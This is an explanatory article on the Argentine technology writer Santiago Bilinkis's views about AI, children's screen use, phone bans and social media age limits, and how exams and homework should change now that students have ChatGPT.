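# Santiago Bilinkis on AI, schools and children's use of technology

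## Who Santiago Bilinkis is and where he has set out his views

Santiago Bilinkis is an Argentine economist, entrepreneur and popular writer on technology. In 1997 he co-founded Officenet, an office supplies company. Over roughly the last fifteen years he has become one of the leading explainers of artificial intelligence (AI) in the Spanish-speaking world, through books, radio, a newspaper column, talks and online video. His audience includes parents, teachers and students, and since 2019 he has spoken about children and screens, exams and lessons, and students who use ChatGPT.

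### From office supplies to explaining technology

Bilinkis studied economics at the Universidad de San Andrés in Argentina and graduated with a gold medal. Fleiderman (2026) recalls in *Bilinkis sobre la IA* that buying over the internet had barely begun when Bilinkis started Officenet with Andy Freire. The company came to lead its market in Argentina and Brazil, and the American chain Staples bought it in 2004. HiCue Speakers, an agency that books him for talks, says he went through every stage of the business, from the first idea to serving as chief executive.

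He founded other companies too. Zonebourse's *Santiago Bilinkis*, an entry in a financial directory, lists the video-game designer Wanako Games (2002), the restaurant-booking site Restorando (2010), the investment firm Quasar Ventures (2012) and the online shop Avenida (2013). The entry is imprecise in places. It lists Officenet and Staples Argentina as separate companies he founded, though Staples Argentina appears to be Officenet renamed after its buyer. Experiencias' *Santiago Bilinkis*, a booking agency's biography, adds Trocafone, which resells electronics.

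This career gives Bilinkis first-hand knowledge of how people start, run and sell technology companies. But none of these firms was a social network or developed AI models, so he is a well-informed outsider when he explains how TikTok picks its videos or how ChatGPT writes.

His public work began with a blog on entrepreneurship, *Riesgo y recompensa* ("Risk and reward"). In 2010 he attended Singularity University, a training programme on fast-moving technologies at a NASA campus in Silicon Valley. Alacero's *Santiago Bilinkis*, a conference biography, also mentions writing for print media and a column on *Basta de todo*, a popular Argentine radio programme. He shared that column with Gerry Garbulsky, and their broadcast of 6 December 2016, *Temporada 5, Episodio 10*, was about computers that can learn (Bilinkis and Garbulsky, 2016). That was six years before ChatGPT, so he was interested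 in AI before it became a common topic in schools.

Two apparently unpaid roles bear more directly on education. Bilinkis is one of the main organisers of TEDxRíodelaPlata, a Buenos Aires event that puts on short public talks under licence from the American organisation TED. He has also sat on the board of Chequeado, an Argentine fact-checking organisation, since 2015. Checking whether public claims are true is a large part of what he means by critical thinking.

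### Three books

*Pasaje al futuro* ("Passage to the future", 2014) is about the future of work and technologies that are changing the world, including AI and biotechnology. *Guía para sobrevivir al presente* ("Guide to surviving the present", 2019) is about everyday life with existing technology. It contains practical advice on making decisions, cognitive biases (predictable errors of judgement) and thinking critically amid too much information. Bilinkis offers both books as free downloads.

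Bilinkis wrote *Artificial* (2023), a conversation about AI and the human mind, with the neuroscientist Mariano Sigman. Its publisher, Penguin Random House, describes it as a book of reflections on the origin, uses and risks of AI, and expressly not one of predictions. The book also discusses learning. In *Santiago Bilinkis — Artificial Intelligence*, an English-language podcast from the time of the book's release, Robinson reports Bilinkis asking whether AI will be like the car, which encourages people to sit still, or like a bicycle, which takes them further while they keep pedalling. Much of what he says about students returns to that comparison.

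### Standing on education, and interests to know about

On his personal website, *Santiago Bilinkis*, Bilinkis reports more than 100,000 newsletter subscribers and lists a column in the newspaper *La Nación* and a series of video essays, *Futuro en Construcción* ("Future under construction"), whose main theme is critical thinking. HiCue Speakers, an agency that sells his talks, puts his monthly audience across YouTube, Instagram, TikTok and Spotify at tens of millions of people, but it has an incentive to count generously.

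The biographies of Bilinkis list a degree in economics, several companies and awards including a Konex prize for innovative entrepreneurs, but no research on learning and no work as a schoolteacher. So despite his reach, his statements about exams, homework or attention are best read as arguments by an informed citizen rather than an expert in how children learn. They may well be right, but they need support from people who have measured these things.

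Bilinkis also earns money from corporate talks. By his own count he gives about 60 a year, and four agencies represent him. On 15 October 2026, for example, he was the keynote speaker at a Montevideo event of the online retailer Mercado Libre, for which InfoNegocios' *Mercado Libre Experience regresa a Uruguay* (2026) announced more than 2,000 participants. According to his website, all his educational content is free and the site sells nothing. This is compatible with his corporate work, since companies book the talks and the public gets the videos. Since 2021 he has also advised Starlight Ventures, a firm that invests in young American companies across many sectors.

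These interests give him mixed incentives. A speaker whose clients want help with technological upheaval has some incentive to describe it as large and urgent. His criticism of social networks is harder to explain by commercial interest, because he depends on them for his audience, and shorter cuts of his series go out on Instagram and TikTok. In *Santiago Bilinkis con Pedro Rosemblat*, a podcast episode of 21 January, Bilinkis (2026) describes feeds whose algorithms aim to capture attention and push people towards endless scrolling. None of his listed roles ties him to a company that sells teaching software. The only entry close to the subject of children and screens is Wanako Games, from 2002.

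### What generative AI is

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. To build the text-writing kind, engineers run enormous quantities of writing through a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, and adjust those numbers until the program is good at predicting the next fragment of text. Then people or other programs score its answers, and the engineers adjust it again to favour the kinds of answers that score well. When a student types a question, the program builds its reply one fragment at a time, based on the question and what it has already written. The reply can be fluent but false, which matters a good deal if the student cannot tell.

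Bilinkis gave a simpler account at a business conference on 22 November 2023. According to La Nación's *Santiago Bilinkis* (2023), he compared machine learning with three ways people learn. The first was study: a machine given millions of X-rays and their diagnoses can learn to spot injuries that a doctor would miss. The second was trial and error, which he illustrated with TikTok, which tries out videos on a user until it has identified that person's tastes. The third was extrapolation, or applying knowledge from one field to another. He described ChatGPT as an incredibly coherent machine that has no real knowledge but can still produce work better than a human's.

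This is serviceable as teaching. The three ways correspond loosely to methods that engineers use, and the remark about coherence without knowledge is a useful warning to anyone inclined to trust a well-phrased answer. The explanation is less convincing as a description of the systems of 2026, which can carry out long pieces of work whose results others can check. His history was weaker still. He told the audience that the field had made no advances for more than 70 years, until machines began to learn around 2015. But Arthur Samuel had a program learning to play draughts in the 1950s, and banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s. Popular talks simplify, but this error is a reason to check his specific claims one at a time, including the ones about schools.

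### His view of AI in late 2026

Bilinkis gave a series of interviews in October and November 2026. Several circulate mainly through their headlines and the journalists' summaries. Editors tend to pick the most alarming sentence for a headline, so the conversations may have been milder than the titles suggest, but his main positions are clear enough.

Bilinkis thinks AI is the most important technological change in history. He said so to Fleiderman in the interview of 22 October 2026, and had said nearly the same in November 2023, when he described humanity as on the verge of that change. His timescale has changed since then. In 2023 he expected the transformation to take five to ten years, and warned companies that they would not get the three decades they had had with the internet. Aponte (2026) reports in *No quisiera estar en el lugar de nuestros hijos* that by the end of October 2026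 Bilinkis could no longer imagine what the world would look like in two years.

Part of the reason seems to be the arrival of AI agents, programs that use other software to carry out a task over many steps, whereas a chatbot only answers. In Martínez's interview of 25 July 2026, *Santiago Bilinkis*, Bilinkis dates this leap to the start of that year and gives the programming tools Codex and Claude Code as examples. He said most people had not noticed it, that 80% used AI only in very basic ways or not at all, and that many had simply replaced a Google search with a question to a chatbot.

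Round percentages of this kind recur in his statements. In November 2023 he said that 70% of people did not understand what AI was and 90% felt unprepared for it. In *Cómo usar IA para mejorar tu vida personal y laboral*, a podcast episode of 18 June, Bilinkis (2025) says that 70% of people do not yet use it well and warns that not knowing how to use it may become a real disadvantage. He cites no survey for any of these figures, so they are better read as his way of saying "most people". They also measure different things, so they cannot show a trend.

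Bilinkis concludes from the speed of change that planning has become very difficult. In Fleiderman's interview he applies this to companies, advising them to start from a problem, design a solution, test a prototype and accept that failure is part of the process. He does not extend the point to schools there, but planning would be harder for them. A child who enters secondary school in 2026 will leave in five or six years, well beyond the two years that Bilinkis says he cannot picture. If he is right, a school can hardly prepare that child for a known set of jobs. But the same uncertainty also weakens confident forecasts, including any of his own, about which school subjects or skills will lose their value.

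In the headline of his Infobae interview of 27 November 2026, Bilinkis says that if humans create a creature more intelligent than themselves, it is ridiculous to think that humans will set the rules. Yet Hadad (2026), in *Si creamos una especie o criatura más inteligente que nosotros*, also reports him saying that society still has time to debate limits on harmful uses and to steer the technology's development. The two statements are consistent if the debate must happen before any such creature exists. In the same conversation, he called for regulation and named disinformation, computer attacks and the manipulation of society among the dangers. Hadad's summary does not mention a particular law or rule that he would support.

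Bilinkis had himself pointed out a difficulty with this a month earlier. Bartaburu (2026), in *Santiago Bilinkis*, quotes him saying that technology advances at a speed that human institutions cannot match. If parliaments, regulators and schools cannot keep up, much of the burden falls on families and individuals, at least for a while. He said roughly the same in Universidad ORT Uruguay's *Santiago Bilinkis* (2022), an interview of 4 November that year, where he argued that limits on technology used to come from outside and now "we" have to set them. By "we" he may have meant each person or society as a whole. The difference matters for parents, who can set limits at home right away but need politics to set them for society.

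Hadad and Fleiderman do not list schools among the topics of their interviews with Bilinkis. They do list work, and Hadad reports that Bilinkis sees a need for people to learn to use the new tools. In Aponte's headline, Bilinkis says he would not want to be in the place of "our children", referring to the uncertainty that young people face. He sounds gloomier still in an appearance on the streaming channel LUZU. Gallardo reports in *¿Cómo la IA podría matarnos a todos?* that he explained the most dangerous side of AI there. He was more cheerful with Fleiderman, expressing hope about biotechnology and about medicine that might extend the years of youth.

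Bilinkis wants people to learn to use AI, but he has an older worry about delegating to technology. At the 2023 conference he said that people lose skills every time they delegate something to a technology, and that by delegating cognitive tasks to machines they risk losing the capacity to think. Researchers call this cognitive offloading. A twelve-year-old who has AI write a report may never learn to write one, whereas an adult who already writes well loses little. School is therefore where advice to use AI more is hardest to combine with advice to delegate less.

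### The main statements, by date

| Date | Setting | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Public talk | Children, screens and the part parents play |
| 2019 | *Guía para sobrevivir al presente* | Decisions, biases and critical thinking |
| 2020 | Interview | What exams and lessons are for |
| 4 November 2022 | Interview with Universidad ORT Uruguay | Who sets limits on technology |
| 2023 | *Artificial*, with Mariano Sigman | AI and the human mind, including learning |
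| 22 November 2023 | Conference talk, in La Nación | Skills that people lose by delegating |
| 18 June 2025 | Podcast episode | The disadvantage of not knowing how to use AI |
| 21 January 2026 | Interview with Pedro Rosemblat | Algorithms that capture attention |
| 25 July 2026 | Interview with Martínez | Shallow use of AI; the step to agents |
| 18 October 2026 | Interview with Bartaburu | Institutions that cannot keep pace |
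| 22 October 2026 | Interview with Fleiderman | The scale of the change and the difficulty of planning |
| 27 November 2026 | Podcast interview with Hadad | Limits, regulation and work |

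## Children, screens and what parents should do

Bilinkis gave his fullest account of children and screens in a 2019 talk at TEDxRíodelaPlata, "Cómo nos manipulan en las redes sociales" ("How they manipulate us on social media"). Most of the talk is about adults, but at the start and near the end he presents children as the people least able to resist products that companies design to hold their attention.

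Two machine-made summaries, Video Highlight's *Cómo nos manipulan en las redes sociales* and ChatTube's *Unveiling the Manipulation Tactics of Social Media Platforms*, reflect the order of the talk fairly well but are not reliable for its wording. Bilinkis (2019) made much of the same case in his own words in *Guía para sobrevivir al presente*, a December article in the magazine of the Rosario Board of Trade that shares its title with his second book.

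### The talk, step by step

The talk opens with a scene in a bar, where a woman is looking at her phone while her five-year-old son tries to get her attention with gentle gestures rather than shouting. Bilinkis asks how much people, himself included, miss this way, and says people unlock their phones about 150 times a day.

Bilinkis attributes distraction at the dinner table to persuasive technology, which means products designed to change what people think and do. Stanford University had a Persuasive Technology Lab that studied how websites and apps can do this. Bilinkis also links these products to false news and attempts to sway elections.

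Companies first offered free services and later paid for them with advertising, which gave them a reason to collect personal data and keep people looking. In the article, Bilinkis presents this business model as a riddle about who is buying, who is selling and what the product is. Advertisers buy, Facebook or Google sells, and the product is the user's time and attention. A company can only sell the attention of people who are using its service, so it hires experts in neuroscience, psychology and behavioural economics, and its algorithms choose whatever is most likely to keep users there. Competition makes this worse because, while a deodorant competes only with other deodorants, Facebook competes with Netflix, Gmail and Fortnite, and also with sleep and conversation.

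Bilinkis says that companies exploit people's weaknesses. People post their best moments, others compare their ordinary lives with them, and the number of likes turns approval into a public score. He likens this to a small town where everybody watches everybody else, a pressure that people had partly escaped by moving to cities. Another weakness is the wish for love, and he cites a lawsuit accusing a dating company of using false profiles to get people to pay.

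Bilinkis says teenagers are easy targets because their self-esteem is still unsettled. Babies are a new audience, with YouTube videos made specially for them although health organisations advise against it. He cites studies that link early screen use to problems with language, attention, and social and emotional development. But he sees a greater danger in adults who neglect their own part in a child's development, like the woman in the bar, whose son had no screen problem of his own.

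Bilinkis ends by advising people to learn how a company earns its money, so they can work out what behaviour it wants from them. He also suggests they use their phones to create things and share experiences instead of consuming passively.

### The argument as premises

Bilinkis does not number his steps, but the part about children comes to roughly this:

1. Companies that live on advertising earn more when people spend more time with their products.
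2. They therefore build those products to hold attention, and use what they know about human weaknesses to do it.
3. Children and teenagers are worse than adults at resisting this.
4. The companies have little reason to protect them.
5. So adults must do it, which they cannot do while absorbed in their own phones.

The first premise is sound for Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, but several of his examples do not fit it. In 2019 Netflix sold subscriptions and carried no advertising; it added a plan with advertisements in 2022. Subscribers paid the same however much they watched, so the company's interest was in people watching enough not to cancel. The dating company charged its users, and Fortnite earns money by selling players costumes and other extras. A parent who concluded from the talk that the danger lies in free, advertising-funded products would miss some that children like best.

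There is good evidence for the second premise, at least as a claim about intentions. Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said in 2017 that its founders had knowingly exploited a vulnerability in human psychology. Tristan Harris, a former technology entrepreneur who had co-founded the campaign Time Well Spent, made an argument close to Bilinkis's to students at Stanford two years before the talk. In *Making Technology Less Manipulative* (2017), he argued that human brains are no match for the engineers and designers who compete for their attention. Sociedad Argentina de Pediatría's *Apropiaciones, usos y consumos de redes sociales* (2026) describes the mechanism more neutrally, defining social networks partly by the algorithms that analyse users' data to rank and recommend content. None of this establishes how much harm the products do.

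The remedy Bilinkis proposes seems to be his weakest point. He wants readers to lose their naivety and prepare their children, and he calls giving up mobile phones absurd. Yet in the same article he writes that knowing the images on social media are unreal is not enough, because they will still affect how satisfied we are with our own lives. If an adult who knows the images are unreal still feels worse, explaining this to a thirteen-year-old will probably not do much. His premises support changing when and how a child uses these products at least as strongly as they support explaining the business behind them.

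Bilinkis has since revised his picture of social networks. In the January 2026 podcast, he says they are no longer social, since almost everything people see there comes from algorithms and not from friends or acquaintances. This strengthens the claim about design but alters the claim about self-esteem, which in 2019 rested largely on people comparing themselves with others they knew. A teenager in 2026 is more likely to be comparing herself with strangers who post for a living, and it is unclear whether that hurts more or less.

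### The phone count and the Netflix remark

People do reach for their phones very often, but the figure of 150 unlocks a day is weaker evidence of manipulation than it sounds, because it includes actions such as checking the time. In the article, Bilinkis attributes it to a Nokia study and uses it for the number of times people switch on some device, which is once every six minutes of a sixteen-hour day. The analyst Mary Meeker had already used the number in a widely read presentation in 2013. There it covered every reason for picking up a phone, and messages, calls and checking the time all came ahead of social media. Apple put the average for iPhone users at about 80 unlocks a day in 2016.

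Reed Hastings, who then ran Netflix, did tell investors in April 2017 that the company competed with sleep, and Netflix followed with a tweet calling sleep its greatest enemy. But Hastings said "on the margin", which Bilinkis rendered in Spanish as "en última instancia", or "ultimately", which is much stronger. Bilinkis concludes that Netflix is willing to make people act against their own health to earn more. Hastings was talking about how much room the company had to grow, and was probably half joking, but the remark does show that he saw late-night viewing as an opportunity rather than a problem.

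Bilinkis also surveyed 1,500 people for his radio column. 97% thought other people were addicted to their phones, and three in four described their own relationship with their devices as addictive. The respondents were probably his own followers, and "addictive" here has its everyday meaning. Pedrouzo, Krynski and Melamud (2025), in *Nuevas tendencias en el consumo y utilización de redes sociales y videojuegos*, note that the World Health Organization recognised addiction to video games in 2022. The organization has no equivalent diagnosis for social media. They attribute problem use to a combination of causes, and recommend that adults accompany children and teach them to understand the media they use.

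### Do screens harm children's development?

Many studies have found that children who spend more time with screens have more problems. This correlation has at least three possible explanations. Screens may cause the problems, the problems may lead children to use screens more, or something else, such as exhausted parents or a lack of safe places to play, may cause both.

*Vida en pantallas* (2025), a guide from the Paraguayan digital rights organisation TEDIC, tells families that screen use can contribute to social and emotional problems and that children with such problems tend to use screens to cope. Both seem to happen, so a parent who sees an unhappy child playing for hours cannot assume that the game caused the unhappiness. Taking it away may remove the child's way of coping without addressing the cause. The guide also reports that these problems are more strongly linked to video games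 than to general entertainment or learning. If games and lessons have different effects, total hours are a poor basis for judging a child's screen use.

Babies learn to speak largely from people who talk to them and respond. Screens are most likely to harm babies by reducing this interaction, which fits Bilinkis's emphasis on adults. An hour alone with a video may replace an hour of conversation, and a parent's phone can have the same effect even when the child has no screen. Telos, a magazine of the Telefónica foundation, calls this parental "technoference", meaning devices that interrupt parents and children when they are together. It suggests that seeing their parents bored and without a phone may help children tolerate boredom. Parents' phone use and children's behaviour may again affect each other, since a parent worn out by a difficult child has more reason to look for a distraction.

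Bilinkis is less convincing when he presents babies as a new audience. *Teletubbies*, a British television programme for toddlers, began in 1997, and *Great Distractor* (2021), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, records a regular audience of two million by that August. The programme was made for the BBC, which carried no advertising in Britain, so very young children were a mass audience even without the business model he blames. YouTube added an endless supply of videos, chosen for each viewer and available at any hour, which removed the natural moment to switch off that parents have when a programme ends.

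Trials in which teenagers change their habits are better evidence of cause than surveys. According to Forbes México's *Adolescentes de Reino Unido reportan mejoras en sueño y bienestar* (2026), British teenagers whose social media use was restricted reported better sleep and wellbeing. A complete ban on the apps helped their concentration most but also disrupted their social lives most. The teenagers reported these effects themselves and knew their use was restricted, so expectation may account for part of the benefit. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that heavy use is only a symptom of other problems.

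### The objection that every new medium was feared

Bilinkis himself raises the best-known objection, which is that if earlier alarms about new technology were false, the alarm about screens may be too. Earlier generations worried about radio, television and video games, and Socrates thought even writing was a threat.

According to Video Highlight, he replies that people now use phones for entertainment and information as well as communication, so phones are present in more of life than any earlier medium was. He adds that loneliness has reached a record level despite all the connection.

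The first part shows that the effects could be larger, but not that they are bad, since a device with more functions also has more good uses. The part about loneliness is a coincidence in time. It would need evidence that phones caused the rise, and comparable measurements over a long period to support the word "record". (ChatTube has him saying only that loneliness is increasing, which is easier to defend.)

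Bilinkis could have drawn a better reply from his own argument. A social media feed records what each person does and adjusts within seconds to keep that person there, whereas a book doesn't change while someone is reading it and a television channel sends everyone the same programme. Broadcasters also wanted large audiences, and many sold them to advertisers, but they could not tailor a programme to an individual child. This difference makes the harmlessness of radio weak evidence about TikTok, though it does not prove that TikTok is harmful.

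The objection also assumes that the old fears were wrong. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which writing makes people forgetful because they stop exercising their memory. People who can write things down do memorise less, but almost everyone thinks writing is worth that loss. The same may be true of phones, in which case parents have to decide which losses they would accept for their child, and at what age.

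### The first phone

UNICEF and UNESCO surveyed children aged 9 to 17 in Argentina for Kids Online Argentina. They found that 95% had their own phone and had received their first at an average age of 9.6. La Voz de San Justo's *Los niños argentinos acceden al primer celular antes de los 10 años* reports that the survey also found that 80% use social media every day and 46% say their screen time causes them problems, such as lower marks. The last figure is self-reported, but it is high given that children have an obvious interest in keeping their phones.

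The average includes 17-year-olds who got a phone long ago as well as children who have just received one, so it may not reflect the age at which children get phones now. Noticias del 6 cites a survey of 3,011 children in the same age range in Chile, where the average age fell from 11 in 2016 to 8.9 in 2022.

Bilinkis is not known to have recommended an age for a first phone, or to have taken a position on agreements among parents, school bans, minimum ages for social media, or chatbots as companions for children. His call for regulation in November 2026 was about AI. For parents who want a rule, he offers only the general advice he gave in 2019.

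Sebastián Bortnik, another Argentine entrepreneur who writes on technology, gives more specific advice. Goy (2026, 9 November) reports in *Crianza y pantallas* that Bortnik, who has written a guide to raising children in a digital world, advises parents to delay giving their children a phone. Like Bilinkis, he does not want to ban technology, but he wants children to have times and places away from it, including school, sport, reading and family conversation.

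Postponing a phone is hard for one family alone. When nearly all of a child's classmates have phones, the child without one misses the group chat and the invitations sent there, and parents may give in even if most of them would have preferred to wait. This is why some groups of parents, and even some schools, promote the pacts that Noticias del 6 describes, in which families agree to wait together. Children in a pact are less left out because others are waiting too. Pacts also address a gap in the 2019 talk, which treats protection mainly as each adult's responsibility.

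### School bans and minimum ages

Governments have begun to make some of these decisions for parents. In its editorial *Aulas sin celulares*, La Nación welcomed a ban on phones in classrooms that the Buenos Aires provincial legislature passed in 2025. In support, it mentioned that half of third-grade pupils do not understand what they read. But third-graders are about eight years old, younger than the average age at which Argentine children get their first phone, so having their own phones can explain only a little of the problem.

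A Chilean university centre's review, Centro de Políticas Públicas UFT (2025), contains better evidence. It describes a researcher's comparison of schools before and after they banned phones, in a country that let each school decide. After the bans, mental health consultations and bullying fell, and average marks gradually rose. Comparing each school with its own past removes many of the differences between schools, but a school that bans phones may also be acting against bullying in other ways. IBE-UNESCO's *Repensar la currícula del futuro* describes the evidence on bans as inconclusive so far, which seems right.

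The word "ban" also covers very different rules. UNESCO's *¿Celular en las escuelas?* (2026), a survey of Latin American legislation, uses "prohibition" only for a total veto with no exceptions except those written into the rule, and treats restrictions separately. In 2020 Bilinkis said that phones were essential for reaching most pupils. That would be hard to reconcile with a total veto, but he was not commenting on any such law.

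Age limits for social media go further, because they also apply at home. In June, Nierenberg's *Qué saber sobre las prohibiciones de redes sociales planeadas* (2026) reported that Britain would bar under-16s starting in 2027 and that more than ten countries already had restrictions in force. The same month, Qué!'s *Adolescentes y redes sociales* (2026) reported on a scientific review, which concluded that such bans do not improve teenagers' mental health and may have adverse effects. The review favoured digital education.

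This need not contradict the British teenagers' reports. A teenager whose apps are restricted for a study may sleep better, even if a national law achieves little because teenagers get round it or move to other services. Sleep and concentration can also improve without any change in rates of depression or anxiety. The review is a reason to doubt large promises about mental health, but it is too early to judge the laws themselves. Australia's, the first national ban for under-16s, took effect only in December 2025.

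Bilinkis holds that children resist least and that companies will not hold back on their own. These premises would support an age limit, but they more directly support changing how the platforms are designed. Agencia SINC's *Prohibir el acceso a las redes sociales a menores de 16 años*, an opinion piece on Spain's plan to raise its minimum age, asks whether a restriction really protects children or leaves deeper problems of the digital environment untouched. A teenager who joins at sixteen meets the same endless feed, built by companies with the same reasons to keep her there. Rules on automatic playback, notifications or recommendations would protect both her and her parents, though they would cost the companies more and would probably meet more resistance.

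## What exams and lessons should be for

Bilinkis gave his fullest account of exams and teaching in mid-2020, when the pandemic had closed Argentina's schools. He was a guest on a podcast of the education ministry of Misiones, a north-eastern province, hosted by the minister, Miguel Sedoff. Sedoff published the conversations as a book, *El conocimiento se comparte* (2021), which quotes Bilinkis at length. Bilinkis thought the emergency had forced schools out of some bad habits, and he asked whether anyone really wanted to go back to the schooling of 2019.

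### The case against the closed-book factual exam

Bilinkis calls exams that test remembered facts without notes or help the worst method of assessment. He says pupils memorise the material the night before, repeat it like parrots and forget it fifteen seconds after the exam ends. Schools, he says, have relied mainly on this method for a hundred years.

He also argues from adult life. If he had to write something about education, he would message Sedoff or Melina Furman, an education researcher who also appears in the book. If he had nobody to ask, he would use Google. An exam that forbids both prepares pupils for a situation they will rarely meet. He thinks it is fine to ask a friend who knows more, but not to have the friend solve the problem, a limit that became important later.

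The complaint about forgetting is fair, but it applies mostly to cramming. Students would forget less if teachers gave short tests throughout the year that returned to old material, even if the tests were closed-book. The argument from adult life is weaker, because training often looks unlike the activity it prepares people for. Pianists, for example, practise scales that they wouldn't perform in a concert. Some adults also have to rely on memory, such as an interpreter in mid-sentence or a nurse in an emergency.

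Bilinkis also doesn't separate whether an exam is closed-book from whether its questions are factual. A teacher can ask for dates in an open-book exam, or for a reasoned argument in a closed-book one. Most of what he dislikes comes from the factual questions, but the change the pandemic forced was that it made exams open-book.

### Open-book exams, essays and cameras

Pupils taking exams at home could use the same device to look up answers on Google or get them from classmates on WhatsApp. Bilinkis thought this was great, because it made the old exam unworkable. Many teachers switched to open-book exams, in which pupils may consult sources, or to essays written alone or in groups. He considered these much better, but admitted that they take far more work to set and even more to mark. He said teachers were working twice as much as before, though he expected the effort to fall once they had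 adapted.

That seems right for setting exams, since teachers can share and reuse good questions. Marking is harder to speed up. A teacher with five classes of thirty who spends ten minutes on each essay needs 25 hours to mark one round. Short factual tests, at two minutes each, would take five hours. Unless somebody pays for the extra hours, teachers will probably set fewer essays or skim them.

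Work done at home also raises a fairness problem. In another episode, Sedoff told the education researcher Axel Rivas that Misiones had suspended numerical marks during the emergency because they would have reflected the family's circumstances rather than the student. Rivas agreed, but said secondary school students might ask why they should do an exercise that earned no mark. Bilinkis's proposals raise the fairness problem even in normal times. A pupil whose mother teaches history can consult her about an essay, as adults consult their friends, but her help may affect a mark that is supposed to reflect only the pupil.

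Some institutions tried to preserve the traditional memory exam by filming students. One of Bilinkis's sons was about to take an exam in which a second device had to film him so that the examiners could see whether he picked up a phone or changed tabs. Some Argentine universities were using American software that opens the exam in its own browser, films the student throughout and alerts the teacher if the student switches to another application. Bilinkis called these measures persecutory and saw them as an attempt to restore the memory exam in conditions that no longer suited it.

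Others objected too. In 2022 a federal judge in Ohio ruled that Cleveland State University had violated a student's constitutional rights by scanning his bedroom before a remote test. But supervision is useful for more than memory exams, because it also stops someone else from taking the student's place when the questions require thought. Schools can supervise students in an ordinary classroom without filming their bedrooms.

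### One battle, three conditions

Bilinkis gives the date of the battle of Caseros as an example of a factual question. In that battle, on 3 February 1852, Justo José de Urquiza defeated Juan Manuel de Rosas, who had dominated Argentina for most of two decades. Bilinkis contrasts this with questions that pupils have to work out, but does not give one about Caseros. A suitable one might be why Urquiza, for years an ally of Rosas, turned against him, and which account of his reasons is most convincing. Pupils could compare Domingo Sarmiento, an enemy of Rosas who wrote the bulletins of Urquiza's army, with a later historian who admired Rosas. They could also look at the economic interests of Urquiza's province, which wanted to trade abroad without going through Buenos Aires.

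A pupil with Google can find the date in a few seconds. Bilinkis says that copying it is even worse than memorising it, because the information never passes through the pupil's brain. The question about Urquiza becomes richer with Google, because the pupil has to find several sources, judge whether they are credible, cite them, combine them and build her own argument. He says someone who can do that is 100,000 times better prepared for the world ahead than someone who can recite the rivers of Europe.

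A chatbot supplies the date as easily as Google does. It also writes the comparison, with references, and in the style of a fifteen-year-old if the pupil asks, so she can hand it in without reading it.

| How the pupil answers | The date of Caseros | Why Urquiza turned against Rosas |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | The teacher learns that she remembered a date, perhaps only until tomorrow | The teacher learns how she reasons about accounts the class has read |
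| With Google | The teacher learns almost nothing | The teacher learns how she finds, checks and combines sources |
| With a chatbot | The teacher learns almost nothing | The teacher learns very little without seeing how she worked |

The 2020 argument therefore depended on a person still having to write the answer, even if a search engine could find the sources. Bilinkis had little reason to spell this out at the time. OpenAI opened GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to a limited group of developers in June 2020, so hardly any teacher could have taken it into account. A pupil could already get an essay from a parent or a paid writer, but that took a willing relative or money, whereas a chatbot will write one for almost anyone with a phone.

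The table also has a cell that Bilinkis does not discuss, for questions that require reasoning and are answered without outside help. A teacher can hand out two short printed accounts of Urquiza's motives and have pupils compare them on paper in class. The pupils do not practise searching, which is a real loss, but they make the comparison themselves.

### Exams and homework since ChatGPT

Students took up chatbots quickly. Hoy Día, an Argentine newspaper, reports a survey at a university institute in which 92% of students used ChatGPT for academic tasks and 59% of teachers had changed how they taught. It also says 80% "of them" had changed their assessment tasks, which could mean 80% of all the teachers or 80% of the 59%, about 47% of the total. The survey covers only one institution, and the new tasks may not work. *Los chats de IA para hacer tareas escolares* draws on interviews with students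 in the first years of secondary school and their teachers. The interviewers had not planned to ask about AI, but the subject came up anyway, and teachers were especially worried about it.

Perfil's opinion piece *Cuando el texto se rinde a la IA, deja de ser prueba* (2026) argues that producing text served for centuries as proof of thought but no longer does. It was never perfect proof, since students could buy essays, but the conclusion seems correct for homework. Software that tries to recognise AI writing has not solved the problem. OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023 because it was not accurate enough, and a false accusation can do a student serious harm.

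It is unclear whether Bilinkis has changed his mind about exams or homework since ChatGPT appeared. He may well have discussed them in his talks, but his best-known statements since then are about other subjects. His 2023 warning about delegating mental tasks would apply to students who let a chatbot write their essays, though he was not speaking about homework.

His 2020 rule about asking a friend, which separates consulting from handing over the problem, also fits chatbots well. A pupil who asks ChatGPT what Urquiza's province exported is consulting, while one who pastes in the question and submits the reply has handed over the problem. The rule is useful to a pupil who wants to learn but not much use to an examiner, who sees only the finished text and cannot tell which the pupil did.

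Teachers can get round this by watching more of the work. They can have pupils write in class, ask for notes and drafts, or talk to each pupil for a few minutes about what she has written. Drafts are the weakest of these, since a chatbot can write them too. Conversations are much harder to fake, but at ten minutes each they would take the teacher with 150 pupils another 25 hours.

In *Jaime Saavedra, del Banco Mundial*, Himitian (2026) reports that Saavedra, a World Bank education specialist, told a congress of some 6,000 teachers that AI could widen educational inequality if it replaces the effort that learning requires. On this view, a pupil who hands in a chatbot's essay misses the practice of writing it herself, even if nobody is deceived.

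### What tests do for memory

The main objection to Bilinkis's case is that recalling something from memory, which psychologists call retrieval practice, makes people more likely to remember it later. If this is right, a closed-book test helps students learn as well as measuring what they know.

In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had 120 university students read two short passages on scientific topics for seven minutes each. The students then spent seven minutes rereading one passage and seven minutes writing down everything they could remember of the other, without feedback. Different groups took a final test five minutes, two days or a week later. After five minutes, students recalled 81% of the passage they had reread and 75% of the one they had been tested on. After two days they recalled 54% of the reread passage and 68% of the tested one, and after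 a week 42% and 56%.

These results explain a good deal of what Bilinkis dislikes. Rereading gives better scores when the test comes almost at once, so a student who crams the night before is making a fairly sensible choice, but then forgets much of the material, as Bilinkis says. The results do not support blaming the test, though, because students forgot less after trying to recall the passage than after rereading it.

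The experiment used short texts and university students, and it measured what they remembered, not whether they could weigh one source against another. It also doesn't show that exams must be closed-book. *Examining the Testing Effect with Open- and Closed-Book Tests* (Agarwal, Karpicke and colleagues, 2008) found that both kinds of test, when followed by feedback, led to better retention than rereading, and that retention after a delay was about equal for the two. This favours Bilinkis's position, but the students in such a study have read the text first, and a pupil who knows she may bring her notes could decide not to study at all.

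Knowledge also matters for judging sources. A pupil who has never heard of Sarmiento will not suspect that he might favour the army whose bulletins he wrote. She will look him up only if something makes her wonder about him, since she can hardly look up every name on the page. So a pupil needs to know some of the facts that Bilinkis would leave to Google in order to use Google well.

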